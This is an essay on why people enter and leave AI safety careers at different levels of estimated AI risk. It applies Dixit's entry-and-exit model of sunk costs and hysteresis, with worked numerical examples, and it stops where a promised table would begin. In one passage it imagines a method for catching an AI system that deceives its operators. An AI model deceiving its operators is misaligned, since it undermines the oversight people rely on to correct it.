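# Entry and exit thresholds in AI safety careers: how the costs of switching shape the field's estimates of AI risk

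## Why joining and leaving AI safety work are different decisions

AI safety is research, policy work and organising that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Many people gave up better pay or a settled career to work in it because they thought a catastrophe likely enough to justify the sacrifice. Opinions about that likelihood keep shifting, but changing careers is slow and expensive. According to an economic theory of investment, sensible people in this position want strong reasons before they switch, and strong reasons again before they switch back.

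A hypothetical software engineer, Ruth, works for a bank and thinks there is about a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. She is worried and reads a good deal about it, but she stays at the bank. When her estimate rises to 20%, she applies for jobs and takes one at an AI safety nonprofit. Some reassuring research then brings her estimate back to 10%, but she has no plans to leave. Her estimate is the same as it was four years earlier, when she was outside the field, and she need not have been mistaken either to stay at the bank then or to stay at the nonprofit now.

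An estimate of 10% is not unusual. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. The median respondent gave at least a 5% probability to human extinction or a comparable disaster, and between a third and a half gave 10% or more. Such figures do not always refer to the same event. According to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25%. That phrase is looser than "extinction". Ruth's *risk estimate* is the probability she gives to a catastrophe caused by AI. Her exact definition of catastrophe matters less here than her using the same one every year.

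### Ruth's thresholds

Suppose first that Ruth could change jobs in either direction with no switching costs. She would still give something up each year she spent in AI safety, mainly salary. Matthew Khoriaty, for example, turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship at the AI safety nonprofit Pivotal at a third of the pay, so he forgoes roughly $130,000 a year (Marketplace, *Only in San Francisco*, 2026). Ruth weighs her sacrifice against the good she thinks her work does, and she thinks it does more good when there is more danger to reduce. (This can fail near certainty, since someone who thinks catastrophe unavoidable may see no point in working on it.) Her *break-even estimate* is the risk estimate at which AI safety work is just worth its yearly sacrifice, assuming no switching costs. If it is 10%, she would join at 11% and leave at 9%, switching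 whenever news moved her estimate across 10%.

Real moves have a *switching cost*, which is whatever a person must give up, in money or otherwise, to enter or to leave. Ruth spent months of evenings studying, went through several rounds of applications, moved to another city and gave up a promotion she had nearly earned. Most of this is now a *sunk cost*, meaning that she has already incurred it and cannot recover it. When she was still at the bank, with an estimate of 11%, just above break-even, she knew these costs lay ahead. Joining then would have gained her almost nothing in the first year, and one reassuring paper could have turned the move into a loss. By waiting another year, she would lose little and learn more. The value of keeping a choice open while uncertainty lasts is its *option value*, and it gives an outsider a reason to wait.

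So Ruth joined only at 20%. That is her *entry threshold*, the risk estimate at which an outsider joins. If her estimate later falls to 9%, the work is no longer quite worth its yearly sacrifice, but the loss is small, leaving has costs of its own, and next year's news may raise her estimate again. She stays until it falls to 5%, her *exit threshold*, the risk estimate at which a member leaves. The range between 5% and 20% is her *band of inaction*, where outsiders stay out and members stay in. When her estimate is inside the band, one can tell where she works only by also knowing which threshold it touched last.

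Ruth's 5, 10 and 20 are made-up figures. Other people will have different break-even estimates and wider or narrower bands. The band disappears only for someone with no switching costs, and while the future is uncertain, even a small switching cost creates a sizeable band.

### An effect that outlasts its cause

Ruth's estimate rose from 10% to 20% and fell back to 10%, but she did not return to her old career. An effect that persists after its cause is reversed is called *hysteresis*.

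The standard example in economics comes from trade. Between 1980 and early 1985 the US dollar rose steeply against other major currencies. Japanese and German manufacturers could undercut American rivals on price and still earn plenty of yen or marks, so many foreign firms entered the American market. They had to find dealers, set up repair and service networks, adapt their products to American rules and advertise to become known. Over the next few years the dollar lost most of its gains, but many of these firms stayed, even though the exchange rate no longer favored them as much. They already had dealers and a reputation, and a firm that left would have had to pay for all of this again to return if the dollar recovered.

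The dollar's exchange rate corresponds to Ruth's risk estimate, and the dealer network corresponds to her training and contacts. A firm can look up the exchange rate, whereas Ruth has to form her estimate from arguments and scattered evidence, but the structure of the choice is the same.

In *Investment and Hysteresis*, the economist Avinash Dixit (1992) described the general pattern among firms. Firms do not invest until the price of their product is well above long-run average cost, and they stay in business through long stretches of operating losses. Textbook theory at the time had trouble explaining both behaviors. Dixit's explanation was that a great deal of inertia is the best policy for anyone making lasting decisions in an uncertain world. This counts against the suspicion that Ruth must be reasoning badly because she needs 20% to be persuaded and 5% to be dissuaded.

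### Why a member stays below break-even

She might still be reasoning badly. Suppose her estimate has fallen to 8%, below her break-even estimate, and she remains at the nonprofit. Three different things could be keeping her there.

Leaving may be hard for her now because she would have to look for work, perhaps move house again, and explain to a new employer what she has been doing. Some AI safety jobs are easier to explain than others. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide to recruiting and training people for the field, lists weak career capital (skills and credentials that employers value) outside AI safety among the drawbacks of that path.

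If Ruth goes back to the bank when her estimate of AI risk is 8%, and some alarming discovery raises it to 25% the year after, she would have to get into the field a second time, which may be difficult. Newcomers usually enter through a fellowship, a training programme of a few months, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is known about hiring in the field, puts the acceptance rate of many fellowships below 3%. That rate probably overstates Ruth's difficulty, because the same review describes a shortage of experienced people. With four years of experience, she might return far more easily than she first entered. But some difficulty would remain, which gives her a reason to stay even if leaving itself were completely easy. The difficulty of her original entry should matter to her now only as a forecast of how hard it would be to enter again.

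Ruth may also feel that she cannot leave after all those evenings of study and the lost promotion. Staying because of what one has already given up, when only future gains and losses should count, is the *sunk-cost fallacy*, and psychologists have run experiments on how strongly it affects people.

A thought experiment separates the sunk-cost fallacy from the two good reasons for staying. In it, Ruth is guaranteed that she can leave tomorrow at no cost and have her job back whenever she asks. If she is at 8% and still stays, neither the cost of leaving nor the cost of returning can explain it, which leaves the money and effort she has already spent. (Fondness for her colleagues is not a fallacy, because it makes the job less of a sacrifice and so belongs in her break-even estimate from the start.) Nobody gets such a guarantee in real life, so it is hard to tell from outside whether a member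 at 8% is sensibly keeping her options open or cannot bear to have wasted four years.

### The people in the field

A *member* is a person who currently works on AI safety. Some members are technical researchers, who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour or try to understand how they work internally. Others write policy, advise governments or lobby them. Members also include fieldbuilders, grantmakers who distribute philanthropic money, and operations staff who handle contracts and payroll. They disagree about what the danger is. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes a coalition in which some researchers care mostly about whether a model does what it is supposed to do, some care mostly about extinction, and some think talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes.

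The most recent proper count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), finds about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 in technical work and 500 in other work, compared with its author's estimate of 400 for 2022. 80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 is probably too low, because the count covers only organisations that call their work AI safety, and guesses that the total is a few thousand people. In spring 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* still listed a reliable headcount for that year among the things that somebody should publish. Olson (2026) suggested in a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people who focus on safety inside the AI companies might all fit on a single transatlantic flight.

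The field is growing fast, whatever its exact size. The 80,000 Hours guide to fieldbuilding estimates that it had a few dozen full-time people in 2017. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, more than the 2025 count for the whole field, though not all of them will find jobs in it. A field growing this quickly will have many members who crossed their entry threshold recently and have had little time to drift since.

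The *candidate pool* is larger. It includes everyone, member or not, who could do AI safety work and holds a risk estimate. Ruth belonged to it when she was at the bank. No one has counted it, but Grace's survey gives a rough sense of its size. A third of the 2,778 researchers in that one survey, or about 900, put the risk at 10% or above, which is not far short of the entire 2025 AI safety workforce. Most of them presumably do other work. The band of inaction could partly explain this, as could a lack of openings or a belief that AI safety research does not help much. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

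### Two questions about the field

When thousands of people are in Ruth's position, the band of inaction affects their individual careers and what the field as a whole appears to believe about AI risk.

The band between the entry and exit thresholds can shift members' average risk estimate away from that of the candidate pool, and from what it would be if switching were free. The entry threshold raises the average by keeping out people with moderate estimates, while the exit threshold lowers it by letting members stay after their estimates have fallen, even below break-even. It isn't obvious in advance which effect is stronger. An outsider who hears that AI safety researchers are on average very worried would like to know how much of the worry comes from what they have learned and how much from who was willing to join.

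The other question is how that average, and the headcount, respond to good news, meaning evidence that lowers estimates of AI risk, such as a dependable method for catching an AI system that deceives its operators. Suppose such a result halves everyone's estimate. A colleague of Ruth's who was at 16% is now at 8%, and if her thresholds are like Ruth's, she stays. If most members are in her position, the field keeps nearly all its staff through a large change of opinion, and someone who judged the danger by the number of people working on it would see almost no change. How many people leave depends on how many were close to their exit threshold when the news arrived.

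### Other reasons to join or leave

People also join and leave AI safety for reasons other than their risk estimates. One is pay, which sometimes favors AI safety. *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…'AI 안전' 인력 찾는 기업들*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, quotes an Anthropic advertisement offering $350,000 to $500,000 a year for alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. That would be a raise for many engineers, who could join without a financial sacrifice and so with a very low risk estimate. Chance encounters matter too. The 80,000 Hours fieldbuilding guide reports that when Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, asked several hundred people in the field how they had come to their careers, more than 60% named a particular fieldbuilding project among the main influences. And because acceptance rates are low, many people whose risk estimates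 have passed their entry threshold apply and are rejected.

Departures are even harder to interpret, because the best-known ones in recent years have come from people who thought the risk was high. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Texas Public Radio, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, 2026). NDTV's list of earlier departures includes Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both quit OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns. None of these departures is an exit in Ruth's sense, because a person who leaves an AI company in protest may go on working on AI safety elsewhere. Kokotajlo, for example, went on to co-write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI could get out of control.

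Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, after objecting to the company's defence agreements, according to NDTV Profit. In Ruth's terms, an employer's contract with the Pentagon makes each year in the job a greater sacrifice for someone who disapproves of it. That raises Turner's break-even estimate for the job, and both thresholds with it, so his estimate of AI risk can end up below the exit threshold without having changed.

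## How a gap opens between the entry point and the exit point

The economic model behind Ruth's entry and exit thresholds derives them from a few costs. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, built it for a firm that can enter or leave a market as often as it likes, paying each time. The firm watches the price of its product, which moves unpredictably. With some adjustments, a risk estimate can replace the price, but the reasoning is easier to follow for a firm because all its gains and costs are in money.

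While in business, the firm makes one unit a year, sells it at a price P and pays a running cost w. Entering costs k and leaving costs l. If the firm leaves and later returns, it must pay k again. It discounts future money at a yearly rate ρ (rho), the interest it could earn elsewhere.

The price follows a random walk, so its past movements don't help predict its next one. Dixit used the version in which the random changes are percentages of the current price. The volatility σ (sigma) is the typical size of such a change over a year. If the price has no upward or downward trend, the best forecast of any future price is today's price.

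### The gap without uncertainty

If the price never changes, a firm that enters earns P − w every year forever, which is worth (P − w)/ρ today. Entering is profitable if this exceeds k, that is, if P is above w + ρk. Here ρk is the yearly interest on the entry cost, and w + ρk is the firm's full cost.

For a firm already in business, k is a sunk cost, so the firm should leave only if its yearly loss exceeds the interest on the exit cost, that is, if P is below w − ρl.

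With w = 1, k = 4, l = 0 and ρ = 2.5%, the firm enters when the price is above 1.10 and leaves when it is below 1.00. At a price of 1.05, a firm outside the market stays out and a firm already in it stays in. So a gap exists even when everyone knows the future, but it is narrow given that the entry cost is four times the yearly running cost.

### One uncertain year

In the next case, the price changes only once. It is now 1.10, and in a year it will rise or fall by 10%, with equal probability, and then stay constant.

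A firm that enters today and never leaves gains nothing on average, because today's price of 1.10 is exactly its full cost. If it can leave for free when the price falls to 0.99, entering is worth 0.20. A firm that waits a year will enter only if the price has risen to 1.21. The business is then worth 8.40 and costs 4 to enter, a gain of 4.40. The chance of this is one half, so waiting is worth 2.15 after a year's discounting. Waiting is better, even though both firms face the same average future price.

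The firm does not wait forever, because waiting also has a cost. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Explaining the Recent Performance of Australia's Manufactured Exports* applies the same one-period argument to firms deciding whether to export. A firm that waits gives up a year of export earnings, and at some price those earnings equal the benefit of waiting.

In the example, that price is about 1.216. A firm that enters then earns 0.216 in the first year, or 0.116 after interest on its entry cost. But if the price falls, it will have paid 4 for a business worth 3.77, and half of that shortfall is also 0.116. Only the possible fall gives the firm a reason to wait, because after a rise it would be in business whether or not it had waited.

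Uncertainty also lowers the price at which a firm leaves. A firm in business at a price of 0.95 will lose 0.05 this year. If the price then rises to 1.045, the business will be worth 1.80, but a firm that had left would not pay 4 to re-enter. So the firm stays, although leaving is free, until the price falls below about 0.913. One uncertain year roughly triples the gap between the exit and entry prices, from 1.00–1.10 to 0.913–1.216.

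### The value of being out and the value of being in

In Dixit's model the uncertainty never ends, so at every price the firm has to compare its value outside the market, V₀(P), with its value inside it, V₁(P). Dixit treated each as a call option on the other, meaning a right to buy it at a fixed price. A firm outside the market can enter by paying k, and a firm inside can leave by paying l.

An outside firm earns nothing, so its owner's whole return has to come from expected increases in its value. At prices where it is best to do nothing, that return must equal what the same money would earn elsewhere:

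½σ²P²V₀″ = ρV₀

The right-hand side is the interest on V₀. On the left, V₀″ is the curvature of V₀. The value curves upward, because a price rise helps an outside firm more than an equal fall hurts it, and so random movement in either direction is good for it on average. An inside firm also earns its yearly profit:

½σ²P²V₁″ + P − w = ρV₁

These equations have simple solutions. An option to enter must be nearly worthless when the price is close to zero, and an option to leave must be nearly worthless when the price is very high. That leaves:

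V₀ = B·P^β

V₁ = P/ρ − w/ρ + A·P^(−α)

The term P/ρ − w/ρ is what the business would be worth if the firm had to run it forever. A·P^(−α) is the extra value of being able to leave, and B·P^β is the value of being able to enter. The exponents α and β depend only on ρ and σ. When ρ is 2.5% and σ is 10%, α is about 1.79 and β is about 2.79.

Four numbers are still unknown: A, B, the entry price H and the exit price L. Four conditions determine them. Two are called *value-matching* conditions:

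V₁(H) − V₀(H) = k

V₁(L) − V₀(L) = −l

Dias, Larguinho and Braumann (2015) write in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* that at either threshold, the gain from using the option to enter or leave equals the cost of using it. At the entry price, being in is worth more than being out by k, the cost of entering. At the exit price, being in is worth less than being out by l, the cost of leaving, so if leaving is free, the two are worth the same.

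Value-matching alone would allow many pairs of thresholds. The best pair also satisfies the *smooth-pasting* conditions, in which a prime means the slope of the value as the price changes:

V₁′(H) = V₀′(H)

V₁′(L) = V₀′(L)

The slopes must agree because a firm would otherwise gain by waiting. The advantage of being in, V₁ − V₀, is a curve that rises with the price. If it were still climbing steeply when it reached k, a firm that waited a moment longer could enter with an advantage above k if the price rose and keep its money if the price fell. The firm should therefore enter only where the curve has flattened out at k, and leave only where it has flattened out at −l.

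No neat formula gives H and L, but a computer finds them at once.

### Dixit's figures

Dixit's central case uses the costs from the example above (w = 1, k = 4, l = 0, ρ = 2.5%) and a volatility of 10%. The firm enters when the price reaches 1.4667, one third above its full cost, and leaves when the price falls to 0.7657, 23% below its running cost. The gap between the two prices is 0.70, compared with 0.10 without uncertainty.

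Putting these thresholds back into the equations gives the loss from entering too early. At a price of 1.10, which an accountant would call break-even, being in business is worth 10.48, or 6.48 after paying to enter. Staying out is worth 8.30, so entering at that price costs the firm 1.82.

The exit price of 0.7657 is more surprising than the entry price, since leaving is free and the firm is losing 0.23 a year by then. At that price, a commitment to run the business forever would be worth −9.37. The right to leave adds 12.39, so the firm is worth 3.02. An outside firm is also worth 3.02, because the price might recover and make entry worthwhile. Above 0.7657 the inside firm is worth more, because it could profit from a recovery without paying 4 to get back in, which is why it keeps operating even at a loss.

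If returning were free as well, the firm would leave as soon as the price fell below 1.00. If returning were impossible, it would stay even longer. Under the limiting formulas in Dixit's paper, which Arcand, Hongler and Rinaldo (2017) reproduce in *Increasing Risk*, a firm that can never come back exits at a price of wα/(1 + α), here 0.64. A firm that can enter but never leave enters at (w + ρk)β/(β − 1), here 1.71.

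Dixit also cut the entry cost to a tenth of its original value, k = 0.4, which is under five months of running costs. Without uncertainty, the entry and exit prices would then be only 0.01 apart. With uncertainty, the firm still waits to enter until the price is 15% above full cost, and stays until the price is 13% below running cost. The gap is about 40% as wide as it was with the original entry cost.

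When switching costs are small, each threshold lies at a distance from w of roughly the cube root of ¾σ²w²(k + l), a rule that follows from the equations above if one ignores discounting. Cube roots of small numbers are much larger than the numbers themselves, so even small switching costs can produce a noticeable gap. With a volatility of 10% and a total switching cost of 0.04, which is two weeks of running costs, the thresholds are almost 7% above and below w.

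### What widens the gap

The table gives the thresholds for several variations on the central case. Dixit reported the first two rows; the others are new solutions of the same four equations.

| Case | Leave / enter without uncertainty | Leave below | Enter above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 1.00 / 1.10 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| Entry cost 0.4 instead of 4 | 1.00 / 1.01 | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| Exit cost 4 instead of 0 | 0.90 / 1.10 | 0.65 | 1.56 |
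| Half the entry cost refunded on leaving | 1.05 / 1.10 | 0.84 | 1.39 |
| Volatility 5% instead of 10% | 1.00 / 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Volatility 20% instead of 10% | 1.00 / 1.10 | 0.66 | 1.78 |
| Discount rate 5% instead of 2.5% | 1.00 / 1.20 | 0.78 | 1.55 |

Each cost moves both thresholds. An exit cost makes a firm slower to leave, but it also makes outsiders slower to enter, because they may one day have to pay it. A refund on exit makes firms quicker to do both. Dias and colleagues let a firm recover a fraction of its entry cost when it leaves, and they allow that fraction to be negative for a copper mine or a nuclear power station, where closing down means paying for a clean-up. Costs can also change over time. The Reserve Bank of Australia paper describes a "vanguard" of early exporters whose experience makes entry cheaper for those who follow, which narrows the gap for them.

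Some firms can also stop producing without leaving. *Alternative Price Dynamics and Valuation of Flexible Strategies* (Bertolosi, Fusai and Kyriakou, 2025) models a project whose owners can suspend production for a fee as well as abandon it for good. When suspension is worth using, the owners abandon the project at a lower price than they would without that option.

Doubling volatility from 10% to 20% widens the gap by about 60%, whereas doubling a small switching cost widens it by only about a quarter. More volatility makes waiting more valuable to an outsider and holding on more valuable to an insider, so the entry threshold rises and the exit threshold falls. Arcand and colleagues report that the gap in this model eventually shrinks at high volatility, but this does not follow from their printed formulas, in which the entry price rises without limit and the exit price falls towards zero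 as σ grows. In the central case with a volatility of 50%, the firm enters at about 2.83 and leaves at about 0.48.

Their own variation on the model is more useful. It adds a lasting trend to the price, equally likely to be upward or downward, and the firm doesn't know which it will get. In their simulations, a stronger trend always widens the gap. They used a discount rate of 25%, ten times Dixit's, so the size of the effect does not carry over to his case.

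The discount rate affects the gap less. A higher rate makes the entry cost more burdensome, so the firm waits for a higher price before entering. It also makes a future recovery less valuable, so the firm exits a little sooner. In the table, doubling the rate raises both thresholds but widens the gap only slightly.

### Prices that fall back

So far we have assumed that a high price is as likely to rise further as to fall. But many prices drift back after a shortage pushes them up, because other producers respond by supplying more. A firm that expects today's high price to fall has less reason to pay for entry, and a firm that expects a low price to recover has less reason to leave.

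Suppose the price tends back towards the running cost, w = 1, and a tenth of any difference disappears each year. Extra revenue of 0.10 a year is worth 4 if it lasts forever, but only 0.80 if it fades at that rate. To cover an entry cost of 4, the price then has to be 0.50 above running cost instead of 0.10, before any allowance for the value of waiting. Expected reversal therefore tends to widen the gap, as Dixit argued.

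Mean reversion also has an effect in the other direction, because a price that keeps returning to the same level cannot move far from it. This reduces long-run uncertainty, so the firm gains less by waiting. Tsekrekos (2013), in *Irreversible exit decisions under mean-reverting uncertainty*, credits this point to earlier work by Sarkar, who found that it brings the entry threshold closer. Tvedt (2022), in *Optimal Entry and Exit Decisions Under Uncertainty*, separates the effect of mean reversion on how much the price varies from its effect on the profits the firm can expect. More variation strengthens hysteresis, while a change in expected profits makes being in business more or less attractive than being out.

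Economists disagree about how much this matters. Tsekrekos (2010), in *The effect of mean reversion on entry and exit decisions under uncertainty*, solved Dixit's problem with a mean-reverting price and concluded that it would be wrong to approximate such a price with a random walk. Bertolosi and colleagues found that in moderately volatile markets the choice between price models hardly changes the best strategy. But they first adjusted the models to have similar averages and variances, which removes part of the difference that reversion makes. I don't think their result justifies ignoring reversion when two prices differ in how long their movements last.

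Richard Baldwin's *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* (1989) examines how long price movements last. Baldwin objected that earlier work had assumed a convenient random process for the price, whereas forward-looking firms respond to the process the price actually follows. He showed that, for a broad class of processes, the firm's problem reduces to the simplest case, in which each period's price is drawn independently of the last.

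In the simplest case, this year's price gives no information about next year's, so the future advantage of being in business is a fixed amount F, whatever the price is today. The total advantage of being in is P − w + F. The firm enters when this exceeds k and leaves when it falls below −l, so its entry price is w + k − F and its exit price is w − l − F. The gap is exactly k + l.

When each period's price is drawn independently, more volatility can shift the two thresholds up or down together but cannot change the distance between them. When prices follow a random walk, more volatility widens the gap. Baldwin's general result is that the effect of volatility on the gap depends on the price process, whereas higher sunk costs tend to widen the gap whatever the process.

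The same calculation suggests why a reduction like his is possible. With other price processes, F is no longer fixed, because today's price helps predict later ones. But the firm can still add this year's profit to the expected future advantage and compare the total with k and −l.

The gap between the thresholds is narrower when price changes persist. With k = 4 and l = 0, it is 4 when each year's price is a fresh draw and 0.70 when the price follows a random walk. With fresh draws, a single good year has to pay for the whole entry cost, whereas persistence makes it likely that later good years will cover part of it. Baldwin found that more persistent shocks narrow the gap for marginal firms and make well-entrenched firms more likely to exit. An established firm can sit out one bad year, but it loses its reason to stay if many more are likely to follow.

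The gap depends partly on how long people expect alarm about AI to last. An engineer who thinks this year's alarm will fade has good reason to stay where she is. If she thinks it will last, a smaller alarm should be enough to make her switch.

### Workers who change jobs

In labour economics, the entry decision most closely resembles job search. An unemployed worker who receives offers one at a time will usually refuse some that are better than unemployment, because accepting one means giving up the chance of a better one. Her *reservation wage*, the lowest she will accept, is therefore higher than the wage that would make a job only just as good as unemployment, much as the firm's entry price is higher than its break-even price. It also rises when offers vary more, since she can turn down the bad ones and wait for a good one. In the simplest search models, however, she stays in the job she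 accepts, so there is an entry threshold but no exit threshold.

*Consumption and Investment with Multiple Job-Switching Opportunities* (Ha and Jeon, 2026) models a worker who can move repeatedly among any number of jobs until a fixed retirement date. Each job has a constant wage and a constant *disutility*, meaning how unpleasant or tiring the work is. Switching costs money, and the cost can depend on the direction, so moving from a bank to a charity may cost less than moving back. The worker also saves and invests part of her savings in a risky asset.

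In this model the wages are fixed and her wealth moves at random. When her investments do badly, extra income matters more to her, and a tiring, well-paid job becomes attractive. When they do well, she can afford to take an easier one. But a small change in wealth will not make her switch, because she moves only when the advantage of the other job reaches the cost of moving. She keeps her current job while the advantage of one job over the other lies between minus the cost of moving one way and the cost of moving the other way. These limits are the same as k and −l in Dixit's model, with the costs weighted by how much a dollar matters to her at the time.

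Unlike the firm, a worker eventually retires, so higher pay has only a limited number of years to repay the cost of getting it. Suppose that going back to the bank would raise Ruth's pay by $40,000 a year and cost her $100,000 in retraining and lost seniority. At an interest rate of 2.5%, Ha and Jeon's formula says that the move adds to her lifetime income only if she has more than about 2.6 years left to work. No career would be long enough if the interest on the switching cost were as large as the raise, which here would take a cost of $1.6 million. This interest is the ρk in the firm's problem. The formula considers only money, but the best date for a move also depends on how she likes the two jobs and on what other moves would later be open to her.

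With more than two jobs, one entry threshold and one exit threshold may not describe when a worker should move. Ha and Jeon construct exact examples in which the circumstances that justify a particular move form separate regions, and between them the worker should do something else. Indirect routes can also determine the switching cost. If moving from a bank to a think tank and then to a policy job costs less than moving straight to the policy job, the switching cost is the cost of the indirect route. Ha and Jeon let the worker make both moves at once, which few careers allow. An AI safety researcher usually has more choices than staying or returning to her old employer, so a single exit threshold is a simplification for her too.

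In their model, a move to lower pay can never increase lifetime income, so a worker who makes one must do it because she prefers the work. The model doesn't account for someone like Ruth, because it assumes that the strength of this preference never changes, while her reason for preferring AI safety work depends on her risk estimate, which changes.

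## The model when a person's risk estimate is what moves

In Ruth's case, the quantity that moves is p, her risk estimate. Unlike a market price, which can rise without limit, p stays between 0 and 1. It also cannot have a trend that everyone knows about, as a price can, if Ruth reasons well.

### Why a good estimate has no trend

If Ruth's risk estimate is 10% and she feels sure it will be 15% next year, she already believes that the evidence supports 15%, and she should raise her estimate to 15% now. If she is unsure what it will be, the average of the estimates she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, has to equal today's estimate. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

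The probability-weighted average of a person's possible future estimates has to equal today's estimate, but the direction of the next change can be easy to guess. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future AI model will be "scary smart". If it is, this person will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Today's estimate is therefore 42%. It has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32 points, so the expected change is zero.

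The rule also limits how likely a large rise in anyone's estimate can be. Nobody should put the chance that their estimate will ever double above 50%, so Ruth, at 10%, should give herself at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 20%. If her estimate moves in small steps, the chance that it reaches 15% before it reaches 7% is exactly three in eight, because that is the only probability that makes the two outcomes average 10%.

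Carlsmith had broken the rule himself. In an earlier report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied that he would put the risk at about 8% if he ever faced such a system. He realised he would be far more frightened than that, so he decided 5% had been too low. The model assumes that Ruth has already made such corrections.

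### Why it moves less near 0 and 1

Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, news that is 1.25 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one multiplies a person's odds of catastrophe by 1.25. Someone at 50% moves to 55.6%, someone at 10% to 12.2%, and someone at 1% to about 1.25%. These increases of 5.6, 2.2 and 0.25 percentage points are roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the person's starting estimate.

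When news arrives continuously in small pieces, this becomes

dp = s·p(1 − p)·dW

Here dW is a random step that averages zero, and s measures how informative a year's news is. Gierens and Neumann (2025), in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability*, derive the same equation for an investor who watches a project's profits to learn which of two possible growth rates it has. Their version of s is the difference between the two growth rates divided by the volatility of the profits. So a belief moves quickly when the two possible worlds look very different and the noise is small. It approaches the truth in the long run but does not reach 0 or 1 in finite time.

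If most headlines about AI would have appeared whether or not a catastrophe was coming, s is low and Ruth's estimate should hardly move, even if the headlines are volatile.

### What each career is worth

Let c be Ruth's sacrifice for each year she works in AI safety, p her risk estimate, and b the good she would expect a year of her work to do if she were certain of the danger. She then expects a year of work to do bp of good. Its net value is bp − c, so her break-even estimate is c/b.

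As in Dixit's model of the firm, the interest on each career's value must equal the income from it plus the expected gain from random movement:

½s²p²(1 − p)²V₀″ = ρV₀

½s²p²(1 − p)²V₁″ + bp − c = ρV₁

V₀ is the value of being outside the field, V₁ is the value of being in it, and ρ is the yearly discount rate. The option to join must be nearly worthless when p is close to 0, and the option to leave must be nearly worthless when p is close to 1. That leaves

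V₀ = B·p^g·(1 − p)^(1−g)

V₁ = A·p^(1−g)·(1 − p)^g + (bp − c)/ρ

where g is the number above 1 for which g(g − 1) = 2ρ/s². The four conditions that fixed the firm's entry and exit prices now fix the two thresholds, along with A and B.

The closest published model, in *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang, 2024), is of a buyer who chooses between a familiar product and a new one of unknown quality. She pays to learn about the new product before choosing. If she buys it, she keeps learning by using it, and she can exchange it for the familiar one for a fee. Her belief that the new product is good follows the same equation as Ruth's estimate, and the solutions contain the same powers. When the fee is higher, her belief must be stronger before she buys the new product and must fall lower before she exchanges it.

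In one of their illustrations, the new product is worth 9 if it is good and 1 if it is bad, and the familiar one is worth 5, so the buyer breaks even at a 50% chance that the new one is good. Under their formula, she returns it only when that chance falls to 2.9% if the exchange is free, or 1.7% if it costs 1. She keeps it this long because using it reveals its quality quickly and because she can never buy it again. Ruth, by contrast, can come back to AI safety, though at a cost. *A Brownian optimal switching problem under incomplete information* (2015) allows such returns. In its model, a manager can switch back and forth between ways of running a business, paying each time, while seeing only a noisy signal of market conditions.

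### A worked example

No published study appears to apply the two-threshold model to AI safety careers, so the figures in this example and the table after it are original calculations from made-up inputs.

The unit is one year's sacrifice, so c = 1. Let b = 10, which puts break-even at 10%. The discount rate ρ is 5% and s² is 0.05. A typical year's news then multiplies or divides Ruth's odds by about 1.25, which moves an estimate of 10% by about 2 points. With these values g(g − 1) = 2, so g = 2 and the solutions are simple:

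V₀ = B·p²/(1 − p)

V₁ = A·(1 − p)²/p + 200p − 20

It is easiest to choose the thresholds first and then find the switching costs that would make them optimal. Suppose a person joins at 15% and leaves at 7%. The two curves must have equal slopes at both points:

at 15%: 200 − 43.44A = 0.3841B

at 7%: 200 − 203.08A = 0.1562B

These give A ≈ 0.640 and B ≈ 448.3. With these values, both curves have a slope of 172.2 at 15% and 70.0 at 7%, as they should. At 15%, being in the field is worth 13.08 and being outside it is worth 11.87, so 15% is the right place to join if the entry cost is about 1.2 years of sacrifice. At 7%, being in is worth 1.91 and being outside is worth 2.36, so the exit cost is about 0.45 years. For someone who gives up $130,000 a year, as Matthew Khoriaty does, that is roughly $158,000 to enter and $59,000 to leave.

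If the estimate never moved, the same costs would produce thresholds of 10.6% and 9.8%. Uncertainty therefore widens the gap from less than one percentage point to eight.

Someone who joined at break-even would lose about a year's sacrifice, because joining costs 1.2 and the new position is worth only 0.20 more than the one she left. A member whose risk estimate is 8% would be better off outside by 0.35, but leaving costs 0.45, so she stays.

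Ruth's thresholds, 20% and 5%, require much higher switching costs. If her estimate still typically moves by 2 points a year, they are optimal only if the entry cost is about 4.4 years of sacrifice and the exit cost about 3.5. If it typically moves by 4 points a year, those costs need to be only about 0.9 and 1.7 years. A wide gap between thresholds may therefore mean that switching costs are high or that the person expects her estimate to change a lot.

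The model also implies that most members eventually leave. Someone who joins at 15% and updates correctly has a 91% chance of falling to 7% at some point, because she thinks there is an 85% chance that no catastrophe is coming and expects the evidence to show this eventually. Even if no catastrophe is coming, though, half of the people who joined at 15% will still be members after about 16 years.

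### People who expect to learn nothing more

The table uses the switching costs from the example, 1.2 years to enter and 0.45 to leave, and varies how much the risk estimate moves. In the last two rows, the future is also shorter.

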